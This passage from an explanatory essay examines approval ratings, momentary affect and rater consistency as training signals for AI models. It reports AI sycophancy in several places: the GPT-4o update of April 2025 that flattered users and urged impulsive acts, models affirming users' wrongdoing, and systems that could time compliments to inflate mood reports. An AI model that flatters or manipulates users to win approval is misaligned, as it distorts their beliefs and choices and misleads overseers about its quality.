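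In September 2025, 530 of the original raters returned. Each talked to both tuned models, to Meta's original, and to a model that had only a written description of the user in its instructions. The four conversations ran side by side, and participants didn't know which model was which. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Emotional wellbeing had not been a topic in the 2023 data.

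| Model | Share choosing its first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Meta's original | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Random choice would have given each model 25%. The preference for the tuned models was clear but modest, and it was no weaker for emotional wellbeing. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more than for the original model for a weekly subscription to the individually tuned model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

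Ratings were also hard to replace. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and full conversations and had it guess the participant's ranking. It picked the right favourite 40% of the time, against 25% for a random guess. Participants also found personalisation based on their explicit judgements more acceptable, at an average of 74 out of 100, than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history, which averaged 53.

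### What else the ratings rewarded

Kirk and colleagues also found that the tuned models wrote more, by about 71 characters in the first reply. An extra 100 characters by itself multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Among four otherwise equal replies, that would raise the longer one's share from 25% to about 34%. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the individually tuned model kept a significant lead.

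They also had a language model score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points gained per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

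Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to a tuned model's rating: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are associations, since nobody varied the traits one at a time, but they suggest that users mostly rewarded specificity, which is useful, and also rewarded sycophancy. Because a rating doesn't show which trait raised it, a developer who trains on the overall rating reinforces both.

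The experiment doesn't show that anyone came to regret the flattery. Participants gave all their judgements within a session that lasted 52 minutes on average, and Kirk and colleagues say they did not test long-term effects. They base their worry about sycophancy on other people's studies.

It also doesn't show adaptation. Over the two-year interval, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, yet participants still preferred models tuned on their 2023 ratings. Two years of use hadn't reversed their preferences between replies, but their standards could have risen a good deal without affecting the result, because they compared the models with each other.

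### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the same side effect in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether replies are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

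An invented example shows how a secondary signal can do this without dominating. Suppose the main signal gives the cautious reply to the angry-message user 8 points and the supportive one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the cautious reply leads by 2(1 − w) − 4w = 2 − 6w, so it loses once w exceeds one third. At one third, the main signal has twice the weight of the thumbs signal, but the thumbs signal separates the two replies by twice as many points, so the two cancel out.

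Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests compare ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update because users liked it.

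By the Sunday after the release, it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. It has since said it will block a release based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good.

The update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, as well as using thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each may have contributed to the episode. It is better established that the A/B test failed. If replies win approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. Side-by-side comparisons protect against a moving standard but not against this problem, because users may also prefer the flattering reply in a direct comparison.

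OpenAI doesn't report whether the people who liked the update in testing were among those who later disliked it. Complaints may have come from different users in a much larger audience. Some people may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, which would be hedonic adaptation, but OpenAI published no evidence of this.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where users discover the consequences of bad advice, but it could strengthen the incentive to lower their expectations.

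### Ratings before and after users act

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations gives a rough picture of users' approval both before and after they act on a reply. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act against her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For instance, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort her beliefs, and one that drafts all her messages to a partner may distort her actions.

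A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement even though the researchers flagged only conversations rated moderate or above.

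Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The risk is therefore greatest in personal advice, where developers most need ratings.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

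| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Above average |
| The user appears to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user appears to have made a value judgement that wasn't hers | Below average |
| The user appears to have acted against her values | Below average |

Anthropic's summary of the research describes this as users approving in the moment, then giving poor ratings once they have acted. That description fits the angry-message case well, but the ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that any user changed her mind. The method also partly explains the low ratings, because the classifier identified harmful actions from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and a user who has just typed that is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

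The same caution applies to false beliefs, which the classifier identified partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". These cases still matter for the choice of signal, because asking users later would often not have corrected their ratings. In a set of about 50 such cases from the main sample, most users still held the false belief, though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. Later ratings are better only if users have since learned the relevant facts and accepted them.

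Other explanations for the high approval remain open. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might press thumbs-up for help she received before the questionable advice. She also never saw a more careful reply, so nobody knows how she would have rated one. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by people who discuss relationships rating more generously, but people who ask an assistant for verdicts might rate more generously whatever the subject. They might also want the verdicts. Anthropic stresses that these users were asking "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and the researchers accept that the ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. Some users might still want to defer after reflecting on it.

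The study can't detect adaptation because it doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they got used to it, which would be a kind of adaptation. Or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. In that case, the ratings a developer trains on would change even though no user had changed their standard.

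### Does a reward model pick up the same preference?

Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling to test whether a reward model scores disempowering replies higher than other replies. A language model generates N replies to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The larger N is, the more the selected reply depends on the reward model's scores.

For comparison, the researchers used one artificial reward model that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always picked them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all replies to a prompt are disempowering. Choosing from four replies, the first model would return a disempowering one only when all four were, which is 0.5⁴ or about 6% of the time. The second would return one about 94% of the time. A reward model that favored neither kind would return one 50% of the time, however many replies it chose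 from.

The test used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts, it chose among up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the number of replies to choose from increased. On this evidence, the reward model doesn't favour disempowering replies as users did in the thumbs data, but it doesn't select against them either.

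The researchers generated 3,600 synthetic prompts and kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give such replies. The model that graded the replies sometimes classed near-identical ones differently, or treated the same advice as harmless because the assistant had added "but you know best". Such grading errors could hide a small preference in either direction.

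The result is still compatible with the other two cases. Kirk and colleagues tuned a model on users' ratings alone, and sycophancy rose. OpenAI believes its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. Sycophancy held steady under Anthropic's reward model, which had honesty among its aims. Training on approval seems to do less harm when another signal limits its influence, though these were different models and nobody has directly compared training with and without such a signal.

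### Advice that seems objective

Feedback logs can't show how the same user would have rated a different reply, but an experiment can assign replies at random, as Cheng and colleagues did in their work on sycophantic advice. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the university's account of the version published in *Science*, the researchers first tested 11 language models on requests for advice. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts where the community thought the poster had. On these and on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the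 person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In the experiments that followed, sycophantic replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Participants also found these replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return with similar questions.

In one experiment in the preprint, 804 people imagined themselves as the person in a dilemma from the forum and read one response from an AI model. Those who read a sycophantic response rated themselves about two points closer to "right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the response 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Both increases were the same in a second experiment, in which people discussed their own conflicts in live conversations.

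Participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective equally often. According to Stanford's account, one reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that the users were right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship beyond money. Users who mistake such a reply for an impartial opinion will rate it as one. Their approval then rests on that mistake, which is a reason to expect that their informed preference would differ.

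The size of the effect on ratings is harder to interpret. In the live experiment described in the preprint, Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with one that gave balanced advice. Part of the 9% effect may therefore reflect users' dislike of being condemned, and the gap might have been smaller if the other model had disagreed tactfully. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between assistants, the options included a neutral one, and a majority still picked the affirming one.

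Participants answered all these questions straight after reading or talking, so the experiments include no later judgements and gave participants' standards no time to change. They do show that a reply can change the person who is about to rate it. If an assistant has just convinced someone that she was right, she has good reason, as she sees it, to rate it highly. This is the incentive Carroll and colleagues identified in ordinary RLHF. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but they leave that to future research.

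The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to adaptation, because participants kept returning to the same kind of assistant. By the end, those who used the affirming assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Their lower satisfaction with other people may reflect a higher standard for people, but a developer would also need to know their standard for the assistant. The developer could ask users to rate the same few replies in the first and last weeks, and to say each time what they would consider an acceptable answer.

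## Affect as the training signal

People judge their satisfaction against a standard, but a feeling such as the pain of a toothache doesn't depend on a comparison. A developer who trained a system on how users feel might therefore worry less about what those users have come to expect. But feelings pass quickly, so the developer would need a way to add them up.

### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

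Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain. Modern economists mostly use it for whatever people's choices reveal. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates the two meanings. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, while experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. Researchers can measure experienced utility from moment to moment (instant utility) or by asking people about the whole episode afterwards (remembered utility).

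They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, although one hurts him.

To evaluate a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues add up instant utility over time and call the result total utility. Suppose the user with the angry message reports her mood on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is neutral. After the supportive reply she feels +4 for an hour, then −1 for the 30 waking hours in which the quarrel is on her mind. Her total is 4 × 1 − 1 × 30 = −26. The cautious reply leaves her at −2 for three hours and neutral after that, so her total is −6. A developer who measured only the first hour would wrongly choose the supportive reply.

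Summing feeling over time depends on several axioms. A neutral hour adds nothing, and raising the feeling at any moment never makes the whole worse. Under separability, replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Simple addition also requires equal steps on the scale. Under these assumptions order doesn't matter, so a bad week followed by a good one is worth the same as the reverse.

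Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with separability and with this neutrality about time. Kahneman and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the feelings should already reflect the effects of order. A strenuous walk feels worse after a morning of tennis, and a mood report taken on the walk will show it. But someone may still think an improving life is better than a declining one, even if the feelings add up to the same total.

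### Cold water and colonoscopies

Remembered utility often differs from the sum of momentary utility. People tend to judge an unpleasant episode by averaging how bad it felt at its worst and at its end (the peak-end rule), and they give little weight to how long it lasted.

In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in for 90 seconds, and the water warmed by one degree during the last 30. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one. Pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds for 21 of the participants, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 0–14 scale, and 17 of them picked the longer trial.

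If their pain had been 8.5 throughout the first minute, the short trial would total 8.5 pain-minutes. The long one would add half a minute at about 6.45, for a total of 11.7. The peak-end rule reverses the order, giving 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. People nearly always choose the shorter trial when researchers present such a pair as hypothetical profiles.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tried the same idea on 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tube's tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removal, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure once the drugs had worn off.

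| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 | No |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 | No |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% | Only after adjustment |

Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 99 pain-minutes for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one. The gentler ending reduced remembered discomfort by about 10% but barely changed this total. The cold-water experiment shows that people suffered more and remembered less, but this trial doesn't, because the extended procedure was on average less than a minute longer.

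Memory was partly reliable. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, but at only 0.10 with duration. Patients' later behavior followed their memories more closely than the pain they reported at the time. None of the real-time pain scores significantly predicted who came back, but 64% of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the mildest on a list of unpleasant experiences returned, compared with 45% of those who ranked it the worst.

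A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation is also a judgement from memory. If the peak-end rule applies to conversations, a user who spends an hour following bad instructions and then gets one charming, correct reply may rate the hour too highly and come back sooner than her experience justifies.

### The case for affect

Reports made in the moment avoid these errors of memory. Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, they also have a natural zero, the feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues compare this zero with the neutral point for temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer one, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling.

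A user can also notice that she is anxious without having a view on what an acceptable assistant would be like. This makes affect an attractive training signal for systems meant to make people feel better, such as an app that helps them through a painful treatment. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases like this, in which somebody has already judged that feelings are the relevant criterion.

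Affect has only a partial advantage over satisfaction. Disappointment is a feeling, so a higher standard can lower a user's mood as well as her rating. Affect also doesn't help with Nadia, who no longer minds the lack of reliable sources. Even a perfect record of her moods would give the developer no reason to supply reliable sources.

### The happiness equation

A more basic objection is that feelings seem to track whether things are going better than expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they moved a slider to report how happy they were at that moment. They won £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise over the session. It was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that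 could be due to chance.

The following equation explained the ratings better than the alternatives that the researchers tried:

Happiness_t = w_0 + w_1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w_2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w_3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Here t is the current trial, and each sum runs over all trials j up to t. The terms are as follows.

- w_0 is the person's baseline.
- CR_j is the certain reward, if she took one on trial j.
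- EV_j is the expected value of the gamble, if she took that instead. It is the average amount such a gamble pays.
- RPE_j is the reward prediction error, the amount the gamble paid minus its expected value.
- w_1, w_2 and w_3 measure how strongly each kind of event affects her.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly its effect fades.

The average γ was 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago has about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of the same reward now.

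All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Suppose a person gains 4 points of happiness per pound of expected value and 8 per pound of prediction error. She wins £2 on a coin toss that could have paid nothing. The expected value was £1 and the prediction error was also £1, so her happiness rises by 4 + 8 = 12. If the coin toss had paid either £2 or £1.60, the expected value would have been £1.80 and the prediction error £0.20, so the same £2 would have raised her happiness by only 7.2 + 1.6 = 8.8.

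On average, the equation explained about 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a shorter version for points on their phones. Both groups played for small stakes over a short time, so the numbers may not apply to an assistant that someone uses for a year.

If they do carry over, affect has some of the faults of a rating with a moving standard. With the invented weights, a reply worth £2 to a user adds 16 points when she expected nothing and 8 when she expected £2. A reliable assistant therefore adds fewer points as she learns to rely on it, but it still adds some because she also enjoys expecting something good. A system can gain by making her too pessimistic, since each pound it takes off her expectation removes 4 points and adds 8 when the reply arrives. Unpredictable quality by itself adds nothing on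 average when expectations are accurate, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out.

Blain and Rutledge (2020) later tested which surprises affect happiness in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. In their task, the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Participants could improve by learning the probabilities, and their happiness followed surprises about those probabilities but not about the size of the reward. On this account, a good mood partly reflects having learned something useful. That is a reason to value it, but it also makes mood a poor measure of how much reward a person received.

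### Agents that are hard to please

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked what purpose such feelings might serve. They simulated reinforcement-learning agents that search a small grid for food. A designer wants an agent to collect as much food as possible, which is the objective reward, but can train it on a different, subjective reward:

f = w_1 r + w_2 (r − Q) + w_3 (r − ρ)

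In this formula, r is the objective reward for a step, and Q is what the agent has learned to expect from that action. The aspiration level, ρ, is a standard the designer sets. The second term therefore represents habituation, and the third represents comparison with something better. Dubey and colleagues treat f as the agent's momentary happiness and acknowledge that this is an assumption.

On a seven-by-seven grid, the best agent that learned only from comparison collected 2,097 points in 2,500 steps, while one that learned from the objective reward collected 1,322. The comparison agent received a negative signal from every empty square, so it moved on to squares it hadn't tried. The objective-reward agent received no signal from empty squares and wandered at random until it found the food. When the food moved during the agent's lifetime, the best agent used both habituation and comparison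 and scored 2,846, compared with 840 for the objective-reward agent.

The better learners were usually less happy. In a task with ten slot machines whose payouts kept drifting, the agent that earned the most had an aspiration level that rose at every step, and its happiness fell steadily. In a task that involved searching a grid for food, an empty square would be mildly pleasant for an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, so it would most likely never discover the food.

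This contented agent suggests a risk in training an assistant to keep users in a good mood. Some dissatisfaction prompts a person to look for something better, and an assistant that soothes it away could leave her with a bad job or a bad assistant. But disappointment did not always help in the simulations. When the aspiration level was too high, agents learned to avoid squares on the way to the food. When ten slot machines paid nearly the same, comparison made agents unhappier without improving their choices. A standard exploration algorithm with no aspirations beat the comparing agents when payouts were fixed, so dissatisfaction is only one way to get a learner to explore.

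### Choosing something other than happiness

People also don't seem to value only their own happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices. One choice was between an $80,000 job that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a $140,000 job that left time for six. Most respondents reported both the option they would choose and the one they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

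The two answers agreed 83% of the time. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% would take the higher salary although they thought the other job would make them happier, and only 1% would do the reverse. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain choices that it did not.

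Happiness predicted choice better when less was at stake. It accounted for 56% of the variation in students' choices between an apple and an orange, but only 24% in their choices between following an interest and pursuing a practical career. Affect may therefore be a reasonable guide for a system that picks music but a poor one for a system that gives careers advice.

Respondents mostly stood by these choices. When the researchers asked students about any reversals they might have made, 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. Weakness of will doesn't explain the pattern, since the main results held when Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they would want themselves to choose instead of what they would choose.

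A defender of affect can object that nobody in the study took a job, and that predicted happiness isn't the sum of feelings that Kahneman and colleagues mean. Some students explained that they were giving up short-lived happiness for long-term success, which might make them feel better in the end. That reply doesn't apply to the students who were putting their families' happiness before their own.

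### Reading feelings from faces, prompts and text

A system could learn from affect much as it learns from ratings, with a reward model that predicts users' feelings instead of their ratings. The difficulty is measuring those feelings.

Facial reactions were an early candidate for the training signal. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching an agent perform a task badly. They trained a neural network to map facial reactions to quantities such as an event's reward or its advantage, the measure that COACH uses. The network could infer from recorded reactions which events in the task were better than others. It improved the agent's behaviour using live reactions, and could also evaluate a robot arm's movements in a task it had not trained on.

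The viewers gave this feedback without any extra effort. They were watching an agent with a clear task, so a wince probably meant that the agent had made a mistake. But a smile at a conversational assistant could mean relief, politeness or amusement at a blunder. A system trained to maximise smiles could also learn to tell jokes instead of answering.

Prompts such as "How happy are you right now?" are less ambiguous, but their timing matters. A compliment just before the prompt would count about twelve times as much as an equally pleasing answer five exchanges earlier, at the rate of forgetting that Rutledge and colleagues measured. A system that could predict the prompts would time its compliments to come just before them. Random timing outside the system's control would help. The developer would also have to track people who stop answering, because losing unhappy users raises the average.

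A system can estimate users' moods from their text without using a camera or interrupting them. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, researchers linked the emotional tone of people's language to the later course of their depression. They also fitted the happiness equation to people's mood ratings and examined whether the baseline, w_0, was related to depressive symptoms and to measures of language. A measure of the baseline would be useful to a developer because it concerns how someone generally feels, not how she reacted to the last reply. But a system rewarded for cheerful text can steer users away from their troubles, and a user who stops mentioning her divorce will look happier even if her mood hasn't changed.

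Even an accurate measure of mood mostly reflects causes other than the assistant, such as a bad night's sleep. A developer can measure the assistant's effect by randomly assigning people to different assistants and tracking their moods for weeks.

### Trials of chatbot use over time

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned close to 1,000 people to use ChatGPT in different ways, including by text and by voice, and followed them for 28 days. The effects of voice on well-being were mixed and depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used it. The heaviest users reported more signs of dependence. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so dependence may have led to heavy use, or heavy use to dependence.

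*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o in a single 20-minute conversation, and about three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had just chatted casually with the model. The trial therefore gave no evidence that advice people trusted enough to follow had made them feel better.

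The clearest evidence that enjoying a system differs from wanting to keep using it comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk and colleagues, who also ran the PRISM-X study, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and ran randomised trials with about 3,500 people in all. Over a month of use, participants found the conversations less appealing but still showed signs of wanting to continue. Using the model for a month had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

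Dubey and colleagues noticed a similar split in a simulated agent whose aspirations kept rising. It kept pursuing rewards even as the simulated pleasure it got from them declined. In such cases affect is a better signal than continued use, because a developer who tracked only return visits would miss the decline. But users' pleasure could also decline through hedonic adaptation to a system that is as good as ever, and mood reports alone would not distinguish this from users realizing that the system is worse than it first seemed.

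## Whether raters hold stable preferences

Approval and affect can both mislead a developer. An alternative is to ask what users would prefer on reflection, but this assumes they have a preference to reflect on. Suppose a user scores the same reply 80 out of 100 in March and 60 in June. Her standard may have risen, or she may have learned that the reply contained a mistake. But she may also have been tired in June, or read the reply next to a better one. Or she may never have had a view about it, and picked a number both times because the form required one.

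Averaging several scores will help if the rater was tired. If she had no view of the reply, averaging can't recover one, though thinking about the reply might lead her to form one.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at other times, as if many were guessing. People with no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

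A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Those considerations may matter to her, so her answer carries some information, but she might think of others if the question were worded differently or asked on another day. People sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected one the higher score, much as annotators contradicted themselves when they rated replies separately and side by side.

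In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to RLHF. They sort raters' responses into four kinds and illustrate them with cases from PRISM, the 2023 dataset of ratings that Kirk and colleagues later used to tune their models.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | 25 |
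| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

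Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136, and in 44 of them the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. Of those 44 cases, 25 (57%) were non-attitudes. This doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among raters in general, because the sample contains only people who changed their scores.

How often people change their scores is also unclear. The paper's main results show 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. An appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of almost 44,000 pairs. The difference may be because the appendix count doesn't require the replies to match.

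Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by judging the content themselves, without asking the raters. They labelled all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about them. But PRISM participants scored up to four opening replies together. Someone might give a plain greeting 100 when the other three are clumsy and 10 when they are charming. The score would then depend on the other replies, which is closer to a moving standard than to having no opinion. The researchers accept that their labels are interpretations, since an unstable preference and an absent one can produce the same scores.

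Raters can score consistently and still disagree about what the question means. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a retest, but averaging their scores would mix two different qualities.

### Raters who count as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

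Some of this was systematic. The first wording of the reactor request scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording seems to have shifted many people's answers in the same direction. Adding more raters wouldn't remove this effect.

In the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency across different prompts. They divided the variation in a person's scores among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation among prompts drawn at random from everything she rated. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme barely helps predict her scores.

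This measure can make careful raters look inconsistent. Suppose one person gives every privacy prompt 70, while another gives the mild ones 10 and the serious ones 90. If their scores vary equally over the whole dataset, the second person counts as less consistent, although she may have noticed which prompts were serious. Raters who counted as more consistent gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They may have judged more reliably, or reacted to the theme without considering the details.

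The flips come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Removing any half of the raters would probably flip some close cases too. The simulation is good evidence that labels from small panels change easily, but weaker evidence that unstable raters are the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

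### The same comparison after three days

A proper retest gives the same person the same task again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply was written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

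Ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. That difference could be due to chance, since the second group had only 29 comparisons and there were only ten people. The figures also slightly understate people's consistency, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Three days is probably too short for much adaptation, so most of the disagreement is likely to be noise or preferences that people constructed anew each time.

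The 68% self-agreement rate is compatible with two different accounts of the raters. In the first, every rater has a stable but moderate preference and picks her favourite with probability p each time. Leaving ties aside, she makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p = 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between the replies' Bradley-Terry scores. In the second, raters have a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, so they agree with themselves in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 of comparisons.

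Two sessions can't distinguish these accounts, but ten can.

| Number of times people make each comparison | Same choice every time, if all preferences are moderate | Same choice every time, if 36% are fixed and the rest are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

A reward model has nothing to learn from a rater who chooses at random. But a rater who picks the same reply 80% of the time has a preference worth learning, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a reward model can defensibly learn from this kind of variation.

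### Changing judgements about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated comparisons this often in a moral setting. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain and their record of violent crime. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five possible sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session.

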